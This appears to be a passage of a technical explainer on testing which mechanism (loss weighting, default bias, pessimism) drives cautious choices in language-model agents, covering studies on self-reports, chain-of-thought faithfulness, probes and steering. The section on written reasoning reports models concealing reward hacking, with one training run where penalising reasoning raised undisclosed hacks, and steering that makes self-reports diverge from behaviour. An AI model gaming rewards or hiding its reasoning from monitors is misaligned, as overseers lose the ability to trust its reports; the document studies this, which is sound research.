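Suppose the tester offers an even chance of winning $1,200 or losing $1,000. The loss-weighted value falls from −$40 to −$400. At a sensitivity of 0.05, an agent with λ = 2 scores −20 logits and practically never accepts. An agent with only a default bias scores 0.05 × 100 − 2.5 = +2.5 logits and accepts 92% of the time. The agents differ because a loss weight has more effect as the stakes grow, while a default bias shifts the score by the same amount at any stakes.

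The prediction assumes that each dollar affects the agent's choices as much at the larger scale as at the smaller one. If the agent's sensitivity per dollar falls tenfold, both mechanisms predict 12% again. The tester can check the assumption by also varying the gain at the larger scale and measuring how strongly the answers respond to each dollar.

Refusing the larger gamble doesn't prove that the agent has a loss weight, since a pessimistic belief would lead to the same refusal. Testing the agent on gambles without losses distinguishes the two explanations.

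### Offer a sure amount

The agent now chooses between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Neither option contains a loss, so an agent with a pure loss weight values the gamble at $50 and takes it 62% of the time. The pessimistic agent believes it has only a one-in-three chance of the $100, so it values the gamble at $33 and takes it 38% of the time. With $400 against an even chance of $1,000, the loss-weighted agent gambles 99% of the time and the pessimistic agent under 1%.

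The table below gives the predicted rate of choosing the gamble under the settings that produced 12% on the original coin gamble. The predictions assume that the agent treats taking the sure amount as declining, and that the range of recent offers grows with the stakes.

| Mechanism | Win $1,200 or lose $1,000 | $100 or nothing, against a sure $40 | $1,000 or nothing, against a sure $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
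| Loss weight | under 1% | 62% | 99% |
| Default bias | 92% | 12% | 92% |
| Starting lean | 55% | 12% | 55% |
| Pessimistic belief | under 1% | 38% | under 1% |
| Ruin avoidance | 92% | 62% | 99% |
| Curved utility | under 1% | 54% | under 1% |
| Range comparison | 12% | 62% | 62% |
| Spread aversion | under 1% | 38% | under 1% |

Only the loss weight predicts refusal in the first column and near-certain acceptance in the last. Pessimism and spread aversion still make the same predictions, but changing the odds separates them. The pessimistic agent takes a 90% chance of $1,000 over a sure $800 80% of the time, while the spread-averse agent almost never does.

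The sure-amount test may fail to separate the candidates if the agent treats the $40 as already its own. The gamble is then an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $40, and a loss weight of 2 predicts that the agent will choose it 38% of the time, the same rate that the pessimistic belief predicts. People do show strong loss aversion when they have to give up a sure thing to accept an offer, as Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Replacing the sure $400 with a 90% chance of $450 removes the obvious reference point. The loss-weighting agent should still choose the even chance of $1,000 about 99% of the time, and the pessimistic agent about 7%.

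Mikaelson and colleagues also ran a stakes test on six models, using hypothetical gambles. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. They looked for each model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount it finds as attractive as the gamble. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, this stayed within 4% of the expected value at all stakes. The four newer models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. Their certainty equivalents went from matching the expected value to about 8% below it for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5% to 15% below for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% below for Claude Sonnet 5.

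A default bias predicts that caution shrinks as the amounts grow, because a fixed push matters less. A constant loss weight measured from the sure amount predicts the same percentage discount at every scale. Logarithmic utility over a fixed budget predicts growing caution, but for these gambles the discount cannot exceed about 13%, which is too small to account for Sonnet 5's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the AI models may be reproducing human caution about large sums, or that safety training may have taught them to be more cautious when the consequences are larger.

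### The St. Petersburg game

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to investigate what produces cautious answers by changing the game. It gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. The prize doubles whenever the probability halves, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, which is infinite. Yet people usually offer only a few dollars to play.

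Most models also gave modest bids. Huang and colleagues ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models gave a finite bid, and the median was $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 models did, and the median was $10.

Four variants then changed the game or the player's circumstances. Huang and colleagues sorted the responses into three patterns. A *human-like* response moves moderately in the direction that earlier research on people suggests. A *computationally rational* response reaches a mathematical limit of the task. A *conditionally rational* response does neither, for example by not changing when the player becomes richer.

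| Variant | Human-like response | Mathematical limit | Models at or beyond the limit, temperature 0 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | Bid less than for the original game | Expected value of $21 | 25 / 26 |
| 100 plays with $10,000 to spend | Bid more than for a single play, but below the limit | $100 per play | 15 / 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Bid more when richer, but not everything | The whole sum | 13 / 13 |
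| Low-, middle- or high-paid occupation | Bid more with each step up in pay | An infinite bid | 0 / 0 |

In the wealth variant, 5 models were human-like and 10 conditionally rational at both temperatures. In the occupation variant, 4 models were human-like at temperature 0 and 6 at 0.7, and the rest were conditionally rational. Across the four variants at temperature 0, only 13 of the 112 response patterns were human-like.

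The 20-toss result is stronger evidence against utility models than the labels suggest. The shortened game never pays more than the original on any sequence of tosses, and sometimes pays less. Yet the counts at temperature 0.7 imply that at least 11 models bid $10 or less for the original and at least $21 for the shortened version. No single loss weight or utility curve can produce both bids if the agent prefers more money to less. More likely, these models calculate the expected value when it is finite and fall back on a conventional small number when it isn't. Huang and colleagues excluded models that couldn't work out the game's expected value, so their sample favours models that can calculate.

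To make the responses more human, they also added "Imagine you are a human" to the question. At temperature 0, this raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27 of 112 and lowered the number of computationally rational ones from 53 to 40. But 73 patterns stayed in the same non-human category, and 5 moved away from the human-like one. At temperature 0.7, the human-like count rose only from 17 to 22.

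The study compared three pairs of Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. At temperature 0, computationally rational patterns fell from 17 to 8 of 42, while human-like ones rose from 2 to 5. Bids fell in 25 of 48 comparisons. At temperature 0.7, human-like patterns fell from 3 to 1. Instruction tuning lowered bids more reliably than it made the models respond to changes in the game as people do.

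Huang and colleagues call this "mechanism-level" evidence, which is too strong. "Response profile" would be a better term throughout. They state that the variants do not identify the internal source of the responses, which could be training data, instruction tuning, safety policies or a tendency to do the obvious calculation. They add in an appendix that the labels classify response profiles, not "latent cognition". The variants can rule out a mechanism that predicts the wrong profile, such as a habit of always bidding $10, but they can't distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same profile.

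### Caution after alignment tuning

Training can change an agent's caution without revealing which mechanism changed. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models with five tasks, asking each question 100 times. The models ranged from risk-averse to risk-loving. Their ranking in a task that split money between a market fund and Treasury bonds changed little when the stakes grew a hundredfold (R² = 0.95), though it was less stable in two other tasks. A stable ranking is useful for choosing between models, but the ranking can stay stable even if a mechanism has a stronger effect at higher stakes in every model.

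Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Mistral-7B, an old model with little previous safety training, changed the most. In one task, it could invest any part of $10 in an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Its average investment fell from $5.65 to $1.05. With $100 to invest, the average fell from $58.75 to zero.

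Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score went with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk appetite. The estimate pools 500 trials per model but is based on only five changes in ethics score, and Mistral's is by far the largest. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90%, barely changed on either measure.

Each dollar invested in the risky asset gains 15.5 cents on average, so an agent that maximises expected value should invest everything. If the agent counts losses twice as heavily as gains, each dollar invested is worth −51.5 cents to it, and it should invest nothing. The trained Mistral's behaviour seems to fit this loss weight of 2, but a learned refusal to gamble would produce the same behaviour.

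Another result supports the refusal explanation. When Ouyang and colleagues told the fully trained Mistral to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it invested zero in all three cases. In the market-fund task, its average scores were 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 out of 10. Such similar answers to different instructions look more like a fixed reply than a weighing of gains and losses. The model's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, which they link to possible pessimism. A simple next test would be to offer the model an investment that cannot lose money, because neither a loss weight nor a pessimistic belief would give it a reason to refuse.

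### Described and experienced risks

A tester can tell the agent that a coin is fair or show it a record of past tosses. A loss weight should make the agent equally cautious in both cases, whereas caution that depends on how the odds are worded may differ between them.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared these two presentations in 20 models and 360 people. It used three pairs of gambles and showed each pair either as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. It also varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

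The models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose as an expected-value maximiser would, and order and gain-or-loss framing had little effect on them. The conversational models were much more sensitive to both. Histories moved every leading commercial model's choices away from expected value, slightly for the reasoning models and sharply for the conversational ones. Many of the open reasoning models also shifted a good deal.

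A shift alone does not show that the agent distorts stated odds. In a sample of only twenty outcomes, a 70% chance may appear as 15 wins, and the agent may also miscount them. For the coin gamble, a tester could show exactly ten heads and ten tails and separately ask the agent to count them.

Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of prospect theory and scored them on choices they had held back. One version has a loss weight, and the other has separate consistency parameters for gains and losses. Both fitted about equally well but described the people in the study differently. On the described gambles, the loss-weight version gave people an extreme value curve, with an exponent of 0.04, and a severe distortion of probabilities. In the other version, their exponent was 0.87, close to that of most of the models, and inconsistent choices over losses accounted for the difference. When every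 outcome is a loss, the loss weight and the consistency parameter appear only multiplied together, so those choices cannot separate them. Ge and colleagues therefore treat the fit as a descriptive summary and not a mechanism.

### Rewording the question

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether rewording a prompt changes how cautious a model is. They offered a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, using 37 rewrites of the prompt with the same content and 31 with an added sentence that should not matter, such as a note that a financial advisor would review the answer. With the most extreme fifth of the variants left out, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.01 tokens, while Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures it reports measure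 variation, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable.

This stability may come from arithmetic. Across successive GPT models, answers became steadier as the answers moved closer to expected value, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. Mikaelson and colleagues found that a firm rule can also produce stable answers. In stories where a bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing, models stayed cautious and hardly reacted to rewording. Their caution was much less stable when the bad outcome was just a lower number. Steady caution therefore suggests that the agent applies one rule consistently, but the rule could be a loss weight or a flat refusal to cross a threshold.

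Changing the setting can affect a model's choices more than rewording the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two countries it preferred while it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or another kind of text. Changing the kind of text shifted its preferences far more than paraphrasing the prompts did. The choices did not involve risk, but the result suggests that a tester who only paraphrases will overestimate how well a fitted preference carries over to a new task. Direct instructions can also change risk preferences. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that prompts designed to do this worked in every type of model it tested.

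### Fitting one utility function to many choices

A more ambitious approach is to fit a utility to everything a model might care about. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a new particle being discovered, and asked which they preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order. The fitted formula gives each outcome a bell-shaped spread of utilities with mean μ and variance σ²:

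P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. The utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option 92.0% of the time on pairs left out of the fitting. The figure was 50.3% for a model that answered at random.

They then compared the utility of a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. For the cautious agent, this comparison would separate a loss weight from a pessimistic belief. With λ = 2, the agent gives the $120 gain a utility of 120 and the $100 loss a utility of −200. These average −40, and the agent also values the coin gamble at −40. The pessimistic agent gives the two outcomes utilities of 120 and −100, which average +10, but it values the gamble at about −27. The comparison cannot separate a loss weight from other utility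 curves, because the two values would match for any of them.

Nottingham's objection that preferences flip with context applies to the averaging in this method. A model that always picks the first option would count as indifferent between the two, even though its answers are completely predictable. Still, random answers could not produce 92% accuracy, so the fitted utilities capture real regularities. It is still unclear whether those regularities hold in the particular context where someone uses the model.

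Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than one of the original two, changed the relative odds of those two, sometimes greatly. Questions that offer only two portfolios cannot detect this problem. Buchanan and Foster nonetheless treat a network's final scores for the answers "A" and "B" as directly observed utilities. This is always mathematically possible because the rule that turns scores into probabilities has the same form as a standard model of noisy utility maximisation. Since it is equally possible for a network that chooses by the position of the letter, it is not evidence that the network calculates a utility.

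Fitted utilities also predict less well when the model can answer freely. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and fairly small model, gave its highest-utility answer to only 36.6% of open-ended questions, though larger models did better. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that a utility function can represent absolute prohibitions only with infinite values. An agent that follows a rule never to gamble with a client's money could therefore look like one with an enormous loss weight. Offering the agent a gamble with no possible loss would separate the two, because the rule still forbids the gamble but the loss weight has no effect.

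## Compare the agent's own explanations with its choices

An agent that uses language can explain why it declined a gamble. The explanation may be a *stated reason*, given when a tester asks directly, or *written reasoning*, the text a model produces while working toward an answer (also called a chain of thought). Either can reveal a mechanism that the tester hadn't listed. If the agent writes that it may not risk a client's money without approval, the tester should add that rule to the list and offer the agent a pre-approved gamble.

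### Turn the explanation into a prediction

An explanation like "I am careful about losses" fits nearly every mechanism on the list, so the tester should ask the agent for numbers. For the coin gamble, if both agents report accurately, the loss-weighting agent would give a 50% chance of tails and a loss weight of 2, and the pessimistic agent would give a 67% chance of tails and a loss weight of 1.

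The tester then uses the reported numbers to predict choices. Suppose the fitted λ is 2 but the agent reports 3. Both values predict that the agent will usually decline the coin gamble, so that gamble can't show which is right. An even chance of winning $250 or losing $100 is a better test, because a λ of 2 predicts 78% acceptance and a λ of 3 predicts 22%.

The tester should ask for the report in a separate conversation, because otherwise the agent can work out its weights from its earlier answers. It also helps to ask an unrelated model to guess the agent's weights. If the guess is as accurate as the report, the report may contain nothing beyond common knowledge.

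### Stated costs in medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made this comparison for medical decisions. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, tested four models on structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model first gave the probability p that the condition was present. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The expected costs of these options are:

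diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed case

defer: cost of deferring

Yamin and colleagues fitted the three costs to the decisions with a logistic choice rule, which can identify only the ratios between the costs. They also asked each model to state its ratios, once for the whole domain and once for particular patients. The table gives the percentage of actual decisions that each set of costs reproduced.

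| Model | Stated for the domain | Stated for the patient | Fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |

All four models overstated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with the ratio fitted to their choices. If a model's stated ratio is 9 but its fitted ratio is 4, the stated ratio favours diagnosis over ruling out once the probability of disease exceeds 10%, while the fitted ratio does so only above 20%. The two ratios therefore favour different choices for patients between 10% and 20%.

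The fitted costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions used to fit them. Even so, Llama's patient-specific costs beat the fitted ones in three of the four domains. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the likelihood of the decisions under the logistic rule, not the number of decisions matched. The wording of the question may also have widened the gap, since asking the models what the costs should be invites a medical norm instead of a description of the model's own choices.

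The largest mismatch was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the stated costs matched none of its decisions and the fitted costs matched 98.6%. Yet that fit may be weak evidence of how the model decides. Under the ordinary prompt, some models almost always deferred, so the fitting procedure estimated a deferral cost near zero. A fixed habit of deferring would produce the same estimate, just as a default bias can be mistaken for a loss weight on the coin gamble.

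Another result casts doubt on whether the models' fitted costs are stable. If beliefs and costs were separate, giving a model the true probability should change only its beliefs. Predictions based on that assumption correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvement in decisions. The correlation rose to 0.75 when Yamin and colleagues also re-estimated the costs from the new decisions. The models acted as if deferring had a higher cost once the prompt included a probability, so a single stated cost ratio could not have been right for both prompts.

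The method also assumes that the agent decides using the probability it states. Random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%, but a systematic gap between the stated probability and the one used would distort the ratio more. An agent that reports a 50% chance of tails but decides as if it were 67% would appear to have a loss weight of 2. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes behaviour and not the mechanisms behind it.

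### Reports about trained preferences

A conflict between an agent's explanations and its choices is easier to interpret if the tester knows which preferences the model learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 invented agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per agent but not the weights.

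Plunkett and colleagues used the models' choices between new options to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these weights, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses do not explain the result.

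A second round of training gave the models examples of correct reports for half the agents. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80. Reports about preferences the experiment had not instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This gain is harder to interpret because a model's untrained preferences about condos or cereals probably follow common sense, so it could report them fairly well by describing what most people want.

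A correlation also doesn't detect some errors that matter for a loss weight. If several agents each reported exactly half their true λ, their reports would correlate perfectly with the true values, but an agent with a λ of 2 would report 1, which means no loss aversion.

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their design from an earlier experiment on risk by Jan Betley and colleagues, also from 2025. Betley's team trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The training data never described the model as bold or cautious, and the later questions contained no clue, but the models still described their new attitude to risk with significant accuracy.

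Neither experiment shows that the models examined their own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training the models on choices may also have taught them to describe those choices correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same objection, suggesting that the models may retrieve a stored fact about themselves.

An agent could correctly call itself cautious without having inspected how it weighs gains and losses. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) studied models trained on behaviours other than caution, such as writing insecure code, and found that adding one fixed direction to the activations could reproduce the self-descriptions that training had produced. A direction of that kind could make an agent both decline gambles and call itself cautious. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026)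 adds that the effect weakens when a behaviour appears only after a trigger, so an agent that is cautious only with large sums might describe itself less accurately.

### Access to the computation or inference from behaviour

Philosophers use *privileged access* to mean a way of knowing your own mind that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you can tell you are hungry without watching yourself eat.

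Whether an agent's report gives the tester new evidence depends on how the agent produced it. If the agent infers its loss weight from general knowledge of how it behaves, the report largely repeats what the tester learned from its choices. A report based on the computation behind those choices could let the tester distinguish between mechanisms that fit the choices equally well.

The standard test of introspection trains a model and a second model on the same data about the first, then compares how well each predicts the first model's behavior. If the first model predicts itself better, it must be using information that the data do not contain. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that models did predict themselves better. But Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could succeed by computing its answer internally and reading off the result. It could then correctly predict "I would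 decline" without having information about why it would decline.

Newer results are less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt changed. Both improved substantially, but each model could also be trained to judge claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself. A tester could therefore have got equally accurate predictions from an outside model.

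Apparent self-knowledge can also have a simple explanation. One model correctly identified its temperature setting. But when asked for a "factual" sentence, it generally reported a low temperature, so it may have been judging the kind of text it had written. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

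Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method in 2025, adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Models reported the concept about 20% of the time and gave no false positives in the control trials. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

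### Changing what an agent reports without changing what it does

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same internal change affects both a model's reported risk-taking and its actual risk-taking. They used steering, adding a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters played two games in which they turned over cards or pumped up a balloon for a growing reward that they could lose. The models also answered one questionnaire about risky activities and one about general personality.

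The effect depended on where the direction came from. Kocielnik and colleagues built some directions from descriptions of a risk-taking person and others from the model's own choices in a game. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded that of random directions. The description-based directions changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed play in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. The choice-based directions changed play in all 16 combinations but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

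Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game often affected both the agent's explanations and its choices. Much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible. Removing those and other surface cues left 32% of that effect.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed a model's reports with one that changed its play, so that the two pushed opposite ways. In 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, either reported risk-taking rose while actual risk-taking fell, or the reverse. An agent can therefore be steered into describing itself as cautious while it gambles more.

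These experiments show that deliberate interference can make reports and choices diverge, but not how often they diverge in normal use. The choice-based directions also kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may reflect habits specific to one game rather than a general attitude to risk. In Betley's study, by contrast, training on risky choices also changed the self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens a link between choices and self-descriptions that is weak in the original model. If so, a self-report may be more informative about caution that came from narrow training than about caution the agent already had.

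### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning seems closer to the decision than questionnaire answers, because the agent produces it before choosing. Suppose the cautious agent writes "0.5 × 120 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −40, so I decline," which is the full loss-weighted formula. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as *faithful* if its steps correspond to the mechanism that produces the answer. The agent's calculation may not be faithful in this sense, because the agent could have been inclined to decline anyway and included the loss weight of 2 to justify it.

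A tester can test this by adding a hint to the coin gamble, such as a note that an adviser would decline, and comparing the agent's answers with and without it. If acceptance falls from 62% to 12% with the hint, but the agent mentions only the size of the loss in its reasoning, its explanation has left out the hint that changed its answers.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models disclose their use of six kinds of hint. They did so in well under 20% of cases, according to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models also did not mention their *reward hacking*, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task. The study concluded that reading a model's reasoning can flag unwanted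 behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Training can make the omissions worse. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

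In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, though this rests on two runs. The model also still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if a developer penalised an agent for writing that it feared losses, the agent might stop writing it and keep declining.

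A stronger test is to edit the agent's reasoning and see whether its choice changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. In the coin example, the tester replaces the 2 with a 1, corrects the total to +10 and lets the agent finish. If the written calculation determines the choice, acceptance should rise from 12% to 62%. If acceptance stays at 12%, the calculation has no effect on the choice.

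Even a rise to 62% wouldn't explain why the agent wrote a 2. The edit test is also more likely to fail on an easy gamble than on a hard problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes evidence that written steps influence answers more on problems that require more computation, and more in models trained specifically to reason.

### How much a report should change the tester's mind

The value of a matching report depends on how often an agent with a different mechanism would give the same one. Suppose a tester considers a loss weight and a default bias equally likely, and 70% of loss-weighting agents would say they give losses extra weight. Suppose 50% of agents with only a default bias would say so too, because human writing about caution often mentions losses. A matching report then raises the probability of a loss weight from 50% to 58%, and the lack of one lowers it to 38%.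 The 70% and 50% rates are invented, and measuring the real ones requires agents whose mechanisms are already known.

A precise number is stronger evidence if agents that don't weight losses would be unlikely to report it. For example, if 30% of loss-weighting agents and only 5% of other agents would report the fitted value, a match would raise the probability that the agent weights losses from 50% to 86%. A match at a loss weight (λ) of 2 would be weaker evidence. Human benchmarks are close to 2, so a model trained on text about prospect theory might report that figure regardless of how it makes its own choices. A reported value of 1.3 that matches a fitted λ of 1.3 would be better evidence.

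When the agent's explanation conflicts with the fitted model, the tester should first check whether the question was about what the agent does or what it ought to do. If the conflict remains, the agent may lack access to its own computation, or the fitted model may be wrong. Testing the agent on new offers can help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent says it never gambles with a client's money and then refuses a gamble that cannot lose any, the tester should trust the fitted loss weight less.

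## Find the modelled quantity inside the network and change it

An agent's choices and explanations are both outputs of the network. To examine the computation that produces them, the tester first looks for a pattern in the activations that tracks a quantity in the formula, such as the loss weight. The tester then changes that pattern and checks whether the agent's choices change as the formula predicts.

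### Reading a quantity with a probe

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At every layer it computes a list of activations for each token, usually thousands of numbers long. Call this list h. A *probe* is a simple predictor that a tester trains to read a quantity off h. Most probes are linear, so they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

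reading = w · h + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b until its readings match known values, such as the size of the loss in each offer. With thousands of weights, a probe can match its training examples by luck, so the tester scores it on new offers.

A *mean-difference direction* is simpler. The tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the quantity of interest, then subtracts the average activations for one version from the average for the other:

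v = μ(high) − μ(low)

The reading for a new prompt is its *projection*, v · h / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The projection measures how far the activations lie along the direction.

The weighing network from the toy case has only two internal values, the weighted gain and the weighted loss, so h = (60, 100) for the coin gamble. Raising the loss from $50 to $100 changes only the second value, which gives v = (0, 50). The projection of h onto v is 100, the gamble's weighted loss.

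A loss weight is harder to read with a probe than a loss is, because it stays the same across offers and a probe can only learn to read something that varies. The tester has to create the variation, for example by using prompts that make the agent bolder or more timid, or by comparing offers it accepted with offers it declined. Either method introduces other differences that the probe may learn instead.

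### Changing a quantity by steering

Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations:

h′ = h + c × v / ‖v‖

The dose c sets the size of the push, and the sign of c sets which way it goes. The remaining layers then compute the answer from h′ instead of h.

In the weighing network, steering with c = −50 lowers the weighted loss of the coin gamble from 100 to 50. The score rises from −2 to 0.05 × (60 − 50) = 0.5, and acceptance rises from 12% to 62%. Setting λ to 1 would have the same effect on this gamble, but steering takes 50 off the weighted loss of every offer, whatever its size. This adds 2.5 logits to every score, exactly as a default bias towards accepting would. If the agent could win $1,200 or lose $1,000, steering would raise its score only from −20 to −17.5 and it would still refuse, whereas with λ = 1 it would accept 99% of the time. To set λ to 1, the tester would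 have to halve the weighted loss instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it.

Real networks, unlike this one, have nonlinear later layers, so a fixed change at an early layer can alter how strongly the later layers respond to a loss. To find out whether it does, the tester has to vary the gains and losses under steering and fit the formula again.

### Directions fitted to the agent's own preferences

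In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) first had Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, choose between two gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this 3,000 times. If the model follows a standard choice rule, the gambles it chooses appear in proportion to how attractive it finds them, so their frequencies measure its preferences.

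Zhu and colleagues then asked the model to describe the appeal of each gamble in a single word and recorded its activations. They used these activations to predict the preference map with Lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero. They used the remaining weights as the steering vector. They built a second vector in the same way from certainty equivalents, measured as the most the model said it would pay for each gamble. A third came from the average difference in activations between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

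The test used four choices, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and the same choice with losses in place of gains. The first two vectors made the model choose the risky option more often when added and less often when subtracted. The word-based vector had little effect.

These results show that the preference vectors can control risky choices, but not that they control a loss weight, λ. Gambles that pay only gains do not involve λ, unless the model treats the sure amount as already its own. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options equally, so it cannot change which is better. A general preference for gambling would explain the results equally well. Zhu and colleagues also picked the best layer for each vector using the same four choices on which they reported its effect, so that effect is probably somewhat inflated.

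Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, trained a probe directly on an agent's choices. Llama-3.3-70B chose between a sure 50 tokens of play money and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. The probe learned to distinguish trials in which the model gambled from trials in which it played safe, and was right on 82% of new preference trials. But the model gambles mainly when the prize is big, so the probe may have learned to detect the size of the prize. Steering along the probe's direction would then make the gamble look better to the model without making it bolder. Comparing trials with the same prize but different choices would remove this problem.

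### A risk direction that also moves patience

In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) used contrasting prompts to draw risk-averse and risk-seeking answers from several language models. They then trained a sparse linear probe, which uses few of the activations, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. This produced a single "risk axis" that reliably ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Shifting the activations slightly along this axis changed those choices in the intended direction.

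The same steering also changed how the models valued delayed payments. Steering towards risk-seeking lowered the implied *discount rate*, the rate at which a payment loses value with delay, so the models became more patient, while steering towards risk aversion made them less patient. In people, by contrast, risk aversion and patience tend to go together. The effect on how the models shared money with another player was weak and varied between models.

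Leng (2026), in a talk of the same title, calls the steering results causal evidence that the axis is "part of the decision mechanism". This is fair, since changing the axis changes the choices. But the axis represents something broader than a loss weight, which plays no part in choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. A pessimistic belief would better explain the link between risk and time choices, because an agent that doubts good outcomes will decline lotteries and will also take money now in case the later payment never arrives. The probe may also have learned differences in the wording of the contrasting prompts along with the attitude to risk.

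### A readable direction that did not move wagers

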